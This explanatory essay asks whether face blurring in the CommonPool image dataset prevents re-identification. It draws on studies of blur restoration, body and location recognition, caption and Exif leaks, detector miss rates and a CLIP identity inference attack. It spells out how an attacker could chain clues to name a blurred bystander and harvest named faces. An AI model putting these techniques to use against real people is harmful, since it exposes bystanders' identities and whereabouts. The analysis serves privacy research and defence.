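An attacker can breach someone's privacy without recovering the original photograph exactly. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on rebuilding faces from the embeddings that recognition programs store, argues that any picture people would take for the same person is a breach, even if the pose, lighting and background are wrong. By that standard, the test of a restoration is whether a recognition program correctly identifies the person from it, regardless of how sharp or lifelike it looks.

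Hao and colleagues report that restoring the most heavily blurred faces raised the recognition rate from 0.9 to 36.7 percent. The restoration program could not have added information about those people, because it had never seen them. It converted the broad features that survived the blur into a form that a recogniser of sharp faces could use. When the same kind of program restored faces obscured by the largest pixel blocks, the recogniser named only 0.6 percent of them correctly. Yet the parrot attack named 32.3 percent of people from the same blocks, so the blocks still contained identifying information that restoration had failed to recover. A dataset builder therefore cannot conclude from a failed restoration that a picture is safe.

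A wrong restoration can also harm a stranger who happens to resemble the restored face. In their survey of the field, Wei and colleagues require that a de-identified face match neither its owner nor anyone else. Blurring does not guarantee this, and an investigator who would have distrusted a blurred face may believe a restored one that looks real.

### From a few hundred candidates to millions

Supporters of blurring can object that the recognition tests above involved only 40, 530 and 300 people. They were also *closed-set tests*, in which the person sought is known to be in the gallery and the program only has to choose the best candidate. The woman in the bicycle photograph may not be in any gallery, so a program trying to identify her would also have to be able to decide that she is missing.

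The objection is serious because false matches increase with the number of comparisons. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that a program wrongly labels a match. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a search through ten million people gives about 100 false matches. Even if the right person is also among the matches, the attacker has about 101 names and no proof of which is correct.

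Rocher and colleagues' formula for records in an incomplete dataset also applies here. If the target is among n candidates and matches, and the false match rate is p, then a match picked at random is correct with probability (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np). The table uses p = 1/100,000.

| Candidates | Expected false matches | Chance that a match picked at random is right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.005 | 99.8% |
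| 10,000 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 10 | 10% |
| 10 million | 100 | 1% |

An attacker would normally pick the closest match, which is more likely to be right than a random one. But blur makes different people look more alike, so the right person is less likely to be the closest match.

A separate test by Hao and colleagues gives some idea of the size of this effect. Their program judged whether a blurred face and another face belonged to the same person. After training on the heaviest blur, it scored a random pair of the same person higher than a random pair of different people 96.3 percent of the time. At that rate, 3.7 percent of strangers would, on average, score higher than the true match, or about 18 people in a list of 500 and 370,000 in a list of ten million. For sharp faces the figure was 97.8 percent, which would still put 220,000 strangers ahead in the larger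 list. The program was therefore too weak for a search of that size even without blurring, and the test was easier than one with new faces because the program had been trained on the same celebrities.

Recognition programs are now much stronger, so old tests can make a method look safer than it is. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested three modern recognisers on 12 newer ways of hiding identity, none of them blurring or pixelation. They set the recognisers to wrongly match 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people, based on three million such pairs, then checked how often they still matched an altered face to its original. Three methods prevented a match for 93 to 96 percent of faces, another seven for at most 27 percent, and the remaining two for none. Matching an altered picture to its original is easier than matching it to another photograph of the same person,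 and a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false matches in a search of ten million faces. Still, the results show that a method can fail against recognisers its designers never tested.

None of these studies measures how often a modern program can find a heavily blurred face among millions of people. Based on the arithmetic, such a search would probably return mostly strangers. This is good evidence that running all of CommonPool through a face search engine would not produce a reliable list of names.

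A person with a blurred face is much easier to identify when the attacker already has a short list of candidates. Suppose a man sees a blurred woman in a street photo and thinks there is a one in five chance that she works at an office on that street, which has a staff page with 500 portraits. His program recognises a blurred face half the time when the person is in the gallery, and its false match rate is 1 in 100,000 per portrait. For every 1,000 such searches, he can expect 100 correct matches and 5 false ones, so a match is right about 95 percent of the time. If blurring raises the false match rate to 1 in 1,000 and nothing else changes, there will be about 500 false matches, and a match will be right only about 17 percent of the time.

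These rates are invented, but they show that how much blurring must reduce accuracy depends on how many people the attacker has to consider. In a search of ten million people, a modest loss of accuracy is enough to hide the right name among wrong ones. If the attacker has a list of 500, blurring must reduce accuracy much further. A former partner who wants to know whether one particular woman was there has only one name to check. An attacker can often compile a short list from the street, the date or the caption, without using the face.

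## Whether captions, backgrounds and bodies identify a person whose face is blurred

An attacker who cannot recognize a blurred face can often use the web address in CommonPool's table to open the original image and run the unblurred face through a search engine. The address does not contain the name of the woman in the bicycle photograph, but an attacker who opens the original can search for her face as if it had never been blurred. The web page showing the picture may also give a date, a place or the names of the people shown.

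### From the blurred copy back to the original

This route fails once the original disappears or goes behind a login. Of the addresses that failed when Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample, just over a third were dead links. Some websites refused to send pictures to the download script but still showed them to a person who opened the address by hand. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, also had records of 21.3 percent of a random sample of 1,000 failed addresses. An attacker could look for the pictures there, though a record doesn't guarantee that the archive kept the picture.

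Pictures also get copied from site to site. Hong and colleagues traced one image, a military document showing a social security number, to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

If the address no longer works, the attacker can look for such copies with a reverse image search, which takes a picture and returns similar ones. Blurring changes only the area around the face, so the shop front, the bicycles and the street can still match. The search finds nothing if every other copy is private or nobody ever copied the picture. It also fails for photographs that a company took itself and never published.

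A program can connect two pictures that aren't copies of each other. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a program search a database of 4.1 million pictures for the closest match to each of 2,644 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The database held other pictures from the same accounts, and in 23 percent of cases the closest match was one of these. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 14 percent if the program had picked among pictures from about the same distance away, regardless of who took them. Photographs from one account tend to share a camera, a style and a region. A match of this kind leads to whoever uploaded the picture, which is only the shop for the bicycle photograph but could be the subject's sister for a picture from a family album.

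### Names and coordinates that blurring leaves in place

Some captions name the person pictured, so no search is needed to identify them. In their sample of one CommonPool entry in a thousand, Hong and colleagues looked for full names that appeared together with a person's religion, race or ethnicity, or sexual orientation, either in the caption or in writing visible in the image. A program flagged possible cases, and the researchers checked them by hand. They found 142 cases, and 139 of the pictures showed human faces. Of those 139, 119 had face boxes, so the script would blur the faces by default but leave the names in place.

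One example was a photograph of a couple with a caption naming a high school student at a queer event. The student had supplied the photograph for a news article. The researchers altered the details of this example to protect the people in it. Many of the other names belonged to celebrities or religious leaders, who would be harmed less by being named in a caption.

The search covered only a few kinds of sensitive fact, so these cases do not show how often captions name people. The same program flagged possible names in 1.3 million of the sample's 12.8 million captions, or about one in ten, but many of those were false alarms.

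The researchers had firmer evidence from résumés. They found 805 that were legible and not obviously fake, and matched 168 of them to a real person's online profile or to news coverage. They counted a match only if the name and at least three other details agreed, such as job title, city and graduation year. From this they estimate that the full collection contains at least 136,000 résumés of people with a public presence online. Some résumés include a portrait. The script would blur the face but leave the name, phone number and work history legible. Software can also mask text, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, note that work on de-identifying images has focused on faces.

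Cameras and editing programs store further clues in the image file as *Exif tags*, which may include the time, the coordinates and the camera owner's name. CommonPool's download tool extracts and saves these tags. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location tag, but the tool had garbled the contents, so Hong and colleagues extracted the tags again for 5,000 of them. Of these, 28.6 percent had exact coordinates, and about 6 percent of the pictures with exact coordinates also had a full name in their tags. If the sample is typical, the full collection has roughly 29 million photographs with exact coordinates, about 1.7 million of them with a name.

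The name in an Exif tag is usually the photographer's. It reveals nothing about passers-by in a tourist's picture of a busy square, but a person photographed at home may well share the photographer's surname.

### Recognising someone by clothes, build and surroundings

When the text gives no name, the attacker has to compare the person in the picture with pictures of known people. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) tested how well this works when the head is hidden. The test used Flickr albums in which annotators had marked people's heads and labelled each with an identity. The imagined attacker has about ten tagged photographs of each person and must identify the same people in untagged ones.

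1. Neural networks compute embeddings of the head, the body and the surrounding scene.
2. A classifier learns from the tagged photographs what distinguishes each person from the others.
3. Another network estimates whether two figures in the same album are the same person, so that an easy photograph can help to identify someone in a difficult one.

The researchers blurred heads in the style of YouTube's tool or covered them with black boxes, then retrained the networks on the altered pictures. In one set of tests, the tagged and untagged photographs could come from the same event, while in the other they came from different days, and people had often changed their clothes. The table shows how often the program named the right person when heads were obscured the same way in both the tagged and untagged photographs.

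| Heads | Same event, 581 people | Different days, 199 people |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| Blurred | 79.2% | 36.0% |
| Blacked out | 71.3% | 23.9% |
| Always guessing the most common person | 0.8% | 2.0% |

When the photos came from the same event, the program still identified 71 percent of people with their heads covered, probably in part because it also used the scene around them. When the photos came from different days, covering the head cut its accuracy by more than half, to 23.9 percent. Its accuracy was 36.0 percent when the head was blurred instead, and the difference reflects the identifying information that remains in a blurred head.

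Clothes are thus a strong quasi-identifier, but usually only for a day. The program recognised 71.3 percent of people with blacked-out heads when it could have tagged photographs of them from the same day. It recognised only 51.1 percent of people with visible faces when it had no such photographs, even though it had fewer candidates to choose from. Oh and colleagues conclude that keeping tagged pictures of an event offline protects a person better than blacking out her head in every picture.

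Hiding the head in only one picture protected people less than hiding it in all of them. When the pictures were taken on different days, the program identified 35.0 percent of people whose head was blacked out only in the photograph being tested, compared with 23.9 percent when it was blacked out everywhere. It could connect the hidden figure to other pictures in the album where the face was visible. A program could make the same connection for anyone whose face is blurred in a training set while the rest of the album is online.

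These networks are ten years old, and body recognition has improved since. An earlier study found that blurring faces made almost no difference to body recognition. But in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025) point out that five of that study's six datasets had no changes of clothing. They put black boxes over faces in two datasets where people did change clothes, and tested four networks trained on 1.9 million images. Accuracy fell on most measures, though less for the two stronger networks.

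Body recognition barely depends on the face when people's clothes stay the same. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) replaced the faces in 50 video clips with artificial ones, then tried to match people at the start of each clip with people at the end. Face recognition dropped from 98.4 to 22.4 percent, but three body-recognition programs still found the right person 95 to 98 percent of the time. In poorer footage from a camera worn by museum visitors, the same three programs succeeded only about a third of the time, with or without the real faces.

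The best programs can now recognize people who have changed clothes, at least in small tests. Ye, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *Identity World Model*, report that their program's first guess was right 92.3 percent of the time after a complete change of outfit, on a benchmark of 200 people. Faces were not hidden, but a program in the same comparison that saw only silhouettes scored 84.0 percent. Both had trained on the same kind of footage as the test. Two older silhouette programs scored 72 and 79 percent with such training, but only 21 and 23 percent after training on a different collection. The tests also used video, which shows how someone walks, unlike a single photograph from CommonPool.

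A search of the whole web by body would mostly return strangers. *TransFIRA+* (2026) reports how a body-recognition program performed on a difficult benchmark. When the threshold allowed one false match per 1,000 pairs of strangers, the program accepted 59 to 65 percent of true matches, depending on how it combined each person's images. At one false match per million pairs, it accepted only 9 to 10 percent. In a search of a million people, the looser threshold would return about a thousand strangers, along with the right person about six times in ten. The stricter threshold would miss the right person about nine times in ten.

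### Working out the place from the picture

An attacker who cannot search everyone can narrow the search by working out where a photograph was taken, much as Sweeney narrowed hers with ZIP codes. Blurring faces does little to prevent this. Jiang and colleagues gave 4,536 Flickr photographs to general-purpose AI models, which had no database of photographs to match them against. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24.3 percent of them within a kilometre of where they were taken, and GPT-6.1-Sol placed 17.2 percent. A specialised program that did use such a database placed 32.7 percent, but only 12.1 percent after the researchers removed other pictures by the same photographers from the database.

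Street scenes seem to be easier. In *VeilLens* (2026), Jin, Li and Sun report that Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview placed 40.2 percent of the images in their location test within 500 metres. The clues can be ordinary parts of the background. In one of their examples, a stone gate with a round arch suggests the Sterntor, a medieval gate in Bonn. When they removed such clues with an image editor, the success rate fell to 14.6 percent. They assume an attacker with no special skills who uploads the picture to a public model. A model that can also use other tools may do better. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes one such system that more than halved the share of photographs left without an answer.

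Models can also guess personal facts, such as how people in a photograph know each other. Jin and colleagues tested whether four models could tell if people were friends, relatives, a couple or coworkers, which a model can infer from posture, distance and shared activity. Editing the pictures to hide these clues cut the models' accuracy by more than 92 percent. This suggests that the guesses depended on what people were visibly doing, much of which can still be seen when only the faces are blurred.

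### The bicycle photograph, clue by clue

Several clues can identify a person together even if none does alone. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) applies the principle behind k-anonymity to images: the risk depends on both the details a picture shows and how they combine with details the attacker can get elsewhere. The table works through the bicycle photograph this way, using invented details and an attacker who never uses the woman's blurred face.

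| Clue | Where it comes from | Auxiliary data | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is in a town of 100,000 people | Caption | Population figures | About 40,000 adult women |
| She wears the lanyard of an engineering firm on that street | Picture | The firm's staff page, with 500 names and portraits | 200 women |
| She has short grey hair | Picture | The same portraits | 12 |
| She is carrying a cello case | Picture | The programme of a local amateur orchestra, which lists one of the 12 as a cellist | 1 |

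The lanyard shortens the list the most and also supplies the names. After the third clue, the woman is still one of 12 possible matches, but only by luck. The cello case then singles her out because few people carry one, just as an obscure film narrowed the search more than a hit did in the Netflix attack because fewer people had rated it.

How far the attacker should trust the match depends on how rare cellists are and how likely the woman is to be one of the 12. Suppose one adult in 500 plays the cello, and people who carry cello cases play the cello. If she is certainly one of the 12, there is about a 2 percent chance that one of the other 11 plays too, and the match is right about 98 percent of the time. However, she could be a visitor wearing the lanyard, or she could have left the firm since the shop took the picture. If the attacker puts the chance that she is one of the 12 at only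 50 percent, the match is still right about 96 percent of the time, because a random passer-by is so unlikely to be a cellist. The match would be less reliable if the street also had a music school, because more passers-by would play the cello.

Without the cello, the attacker would have 12 names, perhaps few enough for a recognition program to pick her out by her blurred face.

The attacker already knew where she worked, and from the photograph also learns where she was, when, and what she was doing. If the shop's page gives the date and she had called in sick that day, her employer could learn that she was out with her cello.

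### Bystanders with no tagged photographs

This example is limited because the attacker needs a staff page, a lanyard and a concert programme. An attacker would have much less information about most bystanders, many of whom have no tagged photographs that a stranger could find. Oh and colleagues ran closed-set tests, so everyone in them had tagged photographs.

People are also somewhat harder to identify when only one or two photographs of them are tagged. With an average of 1.25 tagged photographs per person and all heads visible, the program correctly named 56.8 percent of people when the tagged and untagged photographs came from the same event, and 31.9 percent when they came from different days. Oh and colleagues combined few tagged photographs with hidden heads in a preliminary test of 65 people, using only the first two steps of the method. Across different days, the program was right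 22.2 percent of the time with blurred heads and 11.4 percent with blacked-out ones. Always guessing the most common person would have been right 4.7 percent of the time.

Removing faces can also make it unclear whom a fact is about. *PAL-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI systems can reconstruct people's lives from their photo albums. It identifies 585 chains of evidence across photographs that lead to facts about an album's owner. In 76.1 percent of them, a system needs both faces and text. A system with only the text can learn some facts but not whom they concern, and recognizing a recurring face does not tell it who the person is. Blurring faces would weaken most of these chains unless a system could use clothes or build instead, which the benchmark does not test.

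So the objection is largely right about a stranger who wants to name everyone in CommonPool, but much less convincing when the attacker knows the person. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, a 2025 paper on protecting faces in shared photographs, assumes that close friends can recognise someone from hairstyle, clothing and physique when the face is hidden. A former partner or a colleague doesn't need tagged photographs to recognise a particular woman, and is also the most likely to care where she was that morning.

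The objection also depends on nobody else having taken a picture. At a wedding, a conference or a protest, many people photograph the same crowd in the same clothes, and some of them post the pictures with names. A bystander who has never posted a photograph of herself online may still appear, tagged and in the same coat, in somebody else's album.

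## How many faces automatic blurring misses

Blurring protects only the faces a detector finds, but tests of blurring often leave out detection. Mahloujifar and colleagues, for example, assume a good detector is available and study only what happens to the faces it finds.

### Thresholds, precision and recall

A face detector gives each box it draws a score for how likely the box is to contain a face. Developers choose a *threshold* and discard the boxes that score below it. *Recall* is the share of real faces that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its boxes that contain a face. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, because it keeps more low-scoring boxes, some with faces and some without.

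In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) ran EgoBlur, a blurring tool developed for head-worn cameras, on street footage containing 349 faces. At the default threshold of 0.9, it protected 149 faces and blurred 3 areas that contained no face. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 protected 209 faces but blurred 148 areas by mistake. For privacy, catching more faces matters more than avoiding mistaken blurs, because a missed face leaves someone exposed, while a mistaken blur usually spoils only a small part of the picture.

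To save computing power, CommonPool's curators shrank each picture to 224 pixels on its longer side before running SCRFD. A face 20 pixels wide in a 512-pixel picture was therefore only about 9 pixels wide when SCRFD processed it. The curators then kept the boxes that SCRFD scored above 0.3.

Gadre and colleagues tested SCRFD and Amazon's Rekognition on 3,293 random CommonPool pictures. A detector succeeded on a picture only if it found every clearly visible face. Drawings did not count as faces. The counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

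| | SCRFD | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90.53% | 93.75% |
| Precision | 75.87% | 86.09% |
| Pictures with all visible faces found | 478 of 528 | 495 of 528 |
| Pictures with a visible face missed | 50 | 33 |
| False alarms | 152 | 80 |

SCRFD missed a clearly visible face in 50 pictures, or 1.5 percent of the sample. At that rate, about 194 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion pictures would have at least one such face unblurred. Because the estimate is based on only 50 such pictures, the true number could plausibly be between 140 and 250 million.

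### The audit of 100,000 pictures

Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random CommonPool pictures and compared the results with SCRFD's boxes. SCRFD had detected faces in about 25,000 of the pictures and Rekognition in about 19,000. About a quarter of SCRFD's detections in the curators' test were false alarms, so its higher count doesn't show that it missed fewer faces.

In 1,445 pictures, Rekognition found at least one face and SCRFD found none. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed human faces in 854. Another 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and 234 had no face.

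The 854 pictures are 0.854 percent of the sample, and the same share of 12.8 billion is about 109 million. The usual 95 percent margin of error is about 57 pictures either way, which gives a range of 102 to 117 million. An earlier version of the paper used this range and reported at least 102 million pictures. The current version gives a wider range of 100 to 119 million, which is consistent with a correction that Hong and colleagues apply to other estimates in the paper because making several estimates at once raises the chance of error.

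The true number is probably higher. In roughly 1,500 other pictures, SCRFD found at least one face but Rekognition found more, and the researchers did not check these by hand. If the extra faces were real as often as in the 1,445 pictures, the estimate would rise by nearly 120 million pictures to almost 230 million, which is within the range implied by the curators' own test. Rekognition also misses faces, and the audit could not count those that both detectors missed.

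These estimates are for the full collection as published. About a fifth of the links no longer worked in April 2025, so someone downloading it then would have received around 86 million of the 109 million pictures, if the miss rate was the same for dead and working links.

### Which faces the detector misses

Most of the missed faces are very small. In more than half of the 854 pictures, the face boxes covered less than 400 square pixels, the area of a square 20 pixels wide. A face that small is hard to recognise on its own. But Hong and colleagues also found many clear, high-quality faces, as well as screenshots showing unblurred profile pictures with full names.

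The table shows how many of the 854 pictures had a location or name, in the caption or the picture itself, and how many clearly showed a child under 13. The last column applies the same rates to all of CommonPool.

| Detail | Pictures in the audit | Estimate for CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 155 | 20 million |
| Name | 52 | 7 million |
| Child under 13 | 48 | 6 million |

To see whether some people were more likely to be missed, the researchers compared 400 single-face pictures in which SCRFD had detected the face with 400 in which it had not. The missed faces were smaller, and average brightness was 98 for the missed group and 120 for the detected group. Rekognition estimated an average age of 26 for the missed faces and 34 for the detected ones. It labelled 33 percent of the missed faces and 42 percent of the detected ones as female.

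These differences are too large to be due to chance, but their causes are unclear. Hong and colleagues warn that Rekognition's estimates of age and gender have errors and biases. They also note that other researchers have found detectors to be less accurate for some skin tones, which could be related to the difference in brightness. Poor lighting could also explain the brightness difference, since Yang and colleagues found that Rekognition sometimes missed faces in the dark. Each difference was also tested separately, so the age gap might partly reflect the difference in size, if Rekognition tends to underestimate the age of small faces.

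Gadre and colleagues tested SCRFD for bias using FairFace, a set of face pictures labelled by demographic group. SCRFD found the central face in every picture, so its detection rate was the same for every group. This is reassuring about prominent faces, but provides little evidence about small ones in the background.

Other studies suggest that detectors perform worse on some kinds of pictures. *InfantFace* (2026) scored detectors by average precision, which combines precision and recall across thresholds and has a maximum of 1. SCRFD scored 0.99 on a standard set of face photographs but 0.81 on newborns in hospital. *Face Density as a Proxy for Data Complexity* (2026) found that three widely used detectors made larger errors in counting people in pictures with more faces. A bystander in a crowd may therefore be more likely to stay unblurred than someone posing alone.

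### Why people cannot check billions of pictures

Paid workers corrected the face boxes for ImageNet, but CommonPool has almost 9,000 times as many pictures. Finding missed faces also requires checking the pictures without boxes. At one second per picture, checking all of CommonPool would take 3.6 million hours, or about 1,800 years of full-time work.

Hong and colleagues' audit method could reduce this work. Checkers would look only at pictures in which a second detector found a face and SCRFD found none. At the audit's rate, that would be about 185 million pictures. At one second each, checking them would take one person 26 years of full-time work, or a few hundred people a month or two. But someone would first have to pay to run the second detector on the whole collection, and faces that both detectors missed would remain.

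Builders of small datasets can check all the blurring by hand. For *According to Me* (2026), a collection of personal photographs, videos and emails, people reviewed every processed image and video frame and blurred any faces the software had missed.

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026) describes a partial check of a dataset of 328,239 pictures of data-centre hardware, mostly from the web. The researchers used SAM 3, a general model for finding objects in images, to search for faces, people and number plates. Two of them then checked all 404 test pictures it flagged. The automatic blurring was correct and complete in 169 pictures and incomplete in 9, and it missed an identifiable face in 6 more. This gives a recall of 91.8 percent, which is an upper limit because nobody checked the unflagged test pictures. The researchers corrected 11 of the 15 failures by hand and withheld the other 4 pictures.

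### Whether newer detectors miss fewer faces

The best current tools miss few faces in some settings, but their results vary widely. The table shows how five set-ups performed on the street footage that Buettner and colleagues used. The researchers counted a face as protected if the blur covered at least 80 percent of its bounding box.

| Tool | Faces protected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| EgoBlur, threshold 0.9 | 42.7% | 3 |
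| EgoBlur, threshold 0.5 | 59.9% | 148 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 486 |
| deface | 96.6% | 414 |
| FM-Anonymize | 97.1% | 149 |

The researchers' own method, FM-Anonymize, uses SAM 3 to find people and faces, and a second model to work out where each person's head is and which way it is facing. The researchers tuned it on the street footage, but it also protected 97.8 percent of faces in a public test set that they had not used for tuning. On the street footage, it protected only two more faces than deface, an existing open-source tool, but it made far fewer false alarms.

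FM-Anonymize takes about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, so a thousand such cards would need more than a year to process CommonPool. By default it also leaves faces smaller than 8 by 8 pixels unblurred, because blurring them in the street footage would have protected one more face but caused 526 more false alarms. Buettner and colleagues note that acquaintances or machines might still recognise faces that small.

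*RoboCap-10k* (2026) shows that a face detector misses more faces when it is set to raise fewer false alarms, which damage the data. This dataset for training robots has about 6.5 billion video frames, recorded by cameras on caps that employees wore at work. Its builders trained their own detector and tested it on 1,336 faces. It found 87.7 percent of them at 0.2 false alarms per frame and 77.3 percent at 0.05. RetinaFace, a popular ready-made detector, found 29.8 and 25.1 percent at the same rates.

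The builders chose the stricter setting, although it missed more faces, because false alarms often blurred the hands and tools that the robots were supposed to learn from. At that setting, the detector found only 51.1 percent of faces between 24 and 32 pixels in size. The builders also track each face through the video, so the blur can cover it in frames where the detector missed it. Tracking should protect more faces than the recall figures indicate, but it can't be used on single photographs.

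Newer models and larger input images may both reduce the number of missed faces. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) compared two generations of a detector on the same 13,537 pictures, and average recall for faces rose from 0.298 with the older one to 0.404 with the newer one. Both figures are artificially low because some labels marked whole heads, but the improvement is still informative. For *InFlux++* (2026), a video dataset, researchers ran RetinaFace on each frame at three sizes, from 640 to 2,560 pixels square, because a single size did not reliably find both large and small faces. Even the smallest of these sizes is almost three times as wide as the pictures that CommonPool's curators gave SCRFD.

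None of these tests used CommonPool, so they do not show how many of its missed faces a newer detector would find. A better detector would help only if someone ran it on the collection and users switched to the new boxes. Existing copies would still contain the unblurred faces.

### Face boxes as a guide to faces

CommonPool's published boxes show where each detected face is, so they also help anyone who wants to collect faces. In a random sample of 1,000 pictures that Hong and colleagues could still download, SCRFD had drawn an average of 0.56 boxes per picture. At that rate, the full collection has about 7 billion boxes, although some surround drawings or contain no face.

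The boxes are especially useful together with the captions. A user could search the table for pictures with a single large box and a caption that names a person, then download only those pictures, with blurring switched off. An attacker could use the resulting gallery of named faces to identify people in other pictures. Some names would be wrong, since a caption may name the photographer or someone else who isn't in the picture.

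Anyone could already do this by downloading every picture and running a face detector such as SCRFD, which is free. Publishing the boxes makes it much less work, because a user can skip the roughly three-quarters of pictures in which SCRFD found no face.

Dataset builders can avoid this problem by distributing pictures with the faces already blurred. *RoboCap-10k* released only blurred video and kept the originals, which was possible because its builders had organised the filming themselves. CommonPool's curators published links, so releasing blurred copies would have meant hosting and distributing billions of other people's pictures.

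## What a model trained on blurred faces learns about individuals

If someone has access to a model trained on CommonPool but not to the pictures and captions, what they can find out about a person depends on what the model learned in training, and blurring faces changes only part of what it learns.

### How a caption ties a name to an appearance

CLIP trains on batches of image-caption pairs. For image i and caption j in a batch, the program computes s_ij, the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is higher the more closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. It then turns the similarities into a probability that image i goes with its own caption:

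p_i = exp(t · s_ii) / Σ_j exp(t · s_ij)

Here t is a scaling factor, and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. Training adjusts the model to raise this probability for every pair.

Suppose a photograph of an invented singer has the caption "Anna Keller on stage in Graz", and the batch has two other captions. If the photograph's similarity is 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to each of the others, and t is 10, the probability is 58 percent. Raising the first similarity to 0.4 increases it to 79 percent. The model can do this by moving the embedding of her name closer to the embedding of anything in the picture, including the microphone.

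A second photograph shows her at an airport and a third shows her in a garden, both with her name in the caption. Only her name and her appearance, which includes her hair and build as well as her face, recur in all three pictures, so connecting the two helps the model with each picture. The model can learn this connection without labels marking which words are a name or which pixels are a face.

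### The identity inference attack

To test whether a CLIP model has made such a connection, Hintersdorf and colleagues use an attack that needs the model's outputs but no access to its internal workings.

1. Collect up to 30 photographs of the person and a list of 1,000 names that includes the real one. The other names combine common American first and last names.
2. Insert each name into 21 phrases, such as "a photo of X" and "X at a gala".
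3. For each photograph and each phrase, record which of the 1,000 names gives the closest match.
4. For each phrase, take the name that came up most often across the photographs.
5. If this is the real name for at least one of the 21 phrases, conclude that the person was in the training data.

The vote in step 4 can reveal a weak connection. If the model gives the real name for 9 of the 30 photographs and no other name more than 4 times, the real name wins, even though the model got the other 21 wrong.

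Hintersdorf and colleagues attacked models trained on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. They also trained 18 small models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 2.8 million pairs whose builders had replaced people's names with words such as "actor". They added captioned pictures of 100 celebrities to this set, varying the number of pictures per person from 1 to 75. The table shows how many people the attack revealed to be in the training data, using 30 photographs of each person.

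| Training data | Pictures of each person | People revealed |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Fewer than 300 | Over 69% |
| LAION-400M, largest model | 25 to 50 | About three in five |
| Conceptual Captions | 75 | Over 95% |
| Conceptual Captions | 10 | About two in three |
| Conceptual Captions | 1 | 24.9% |

On the LAION models, the attack never wrongly concluded that someone was in the data. But this result rests on only eight people, because the researchers struggled to find celebrities whose names were missing from LAION's captions. Even if the true rate of false alarms were 30 percent, a test of eight people would produce no false alarms about 6 percent of the time. The small models give better evidence because 100 celebrities had been left out of their data, and the attack wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of them.

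The choice of names could also produce false alarms. A photograph may suggest where someone comes from, so a model could pick a German name over 999 American ones because it fits the face, even if the person was not in its training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues recommend using candidate names from the same culture as the real one, which would reduce this problem.

The result for a single picture is striking, but the conditions favoured the attack. Training went through the data 50 times, so the model processed that picture 50 times. The celebrities' names may also have stood out in a collection with few other names. All these models were trained on unblurred faces.

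### Famous people and everyone else

Later work confirms that CLIP can name celebrities and shows how quickly this ability declines for less photographed people. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, gave a CLIP model pictures of celebrities and a list of 500 names. The model chose the right name 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for random guessing. They then used the number of pictures of each person in Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection of press photographs, as a rough measure of how often that person appears on the web.

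| Pictures of the person in the collection | Named correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% |
| 2–3 | 28.7% |
| 4–10 | 39.4% |
| 11–50 | 51.3% |
| More than 50 | 87.1% |

Even the people in the first row had appeared in the press, so a typical private individual would probably score lower.

The 88.7 percent comes from a closed-set test, in which everyone pictured was on the list of names. Rubab and colleagues also tried a list with only half of the celebrities' names, so the program had to reject pictures of the other half. With the threshold set so that it wrongly accepted 1 percent of those pictures, the program correctly named 55.5 percent of the pictures of people on the list. Someone searching for a stranger's name would face this harder task, because the stranger might not be on the list.

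These results also suggest that the CLIP embeddings in CommonPool's table, which the curators apparently computed before any blurring, may be enough to recover a celebrity's name without the photograph. However, Rubab and colleagues used pictures of single faces, while an embedding in the table represents a whole picture, in which a bystander's face may be a small detail.

### What blurring leaves for the model to learn

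Suppose the detector finds Anna Keller's face in every photograph. The model then trains on her name alongside her hair, her build, the places she goes and whatever the blur leaves of her face. To recognise her in a new, clear photograph, it would have to rely on those features.

General-purpose models use what surrounds a face to recognise people. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, tested how well several models could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. They set each model to wrongly accept 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people as matches. A large CLIP model recognised 65.0 percent of the true pairs when the faces were tightly cropped and 81.7 percent when the hair, ears and shoulders were also visible. AdaFace, a program built for face recognition, fell from 99.1 to 77.3 percent with the wider view because its developers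 had trained it on tight crops. Some of CLIP's improvement may come from pairs of press photographs taken at the same event, which share clothes and backgrounds.

CLIP does much worse when the face and the rest of the picture belong to different people. *Towards Identity-Aware Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Messina, Vadicamo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original CLIP struggled to tell 500 public figures apart after face-swapping software put their faces into everyday photographs of other people. This may be because the hair, body and setting no longer fitted the face, or because the swap lost some of the detail that makes a face recognisable.

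Hong and colleagues point out that models trained on CommonPool's face-blurred pictures can still classify people by race and gender far better than chance. They report the curators' suggestions that the models may pick up this information from outside the face or learn it from faces the detector missed. The curators also mention skin colour, which a blur largely preserves.

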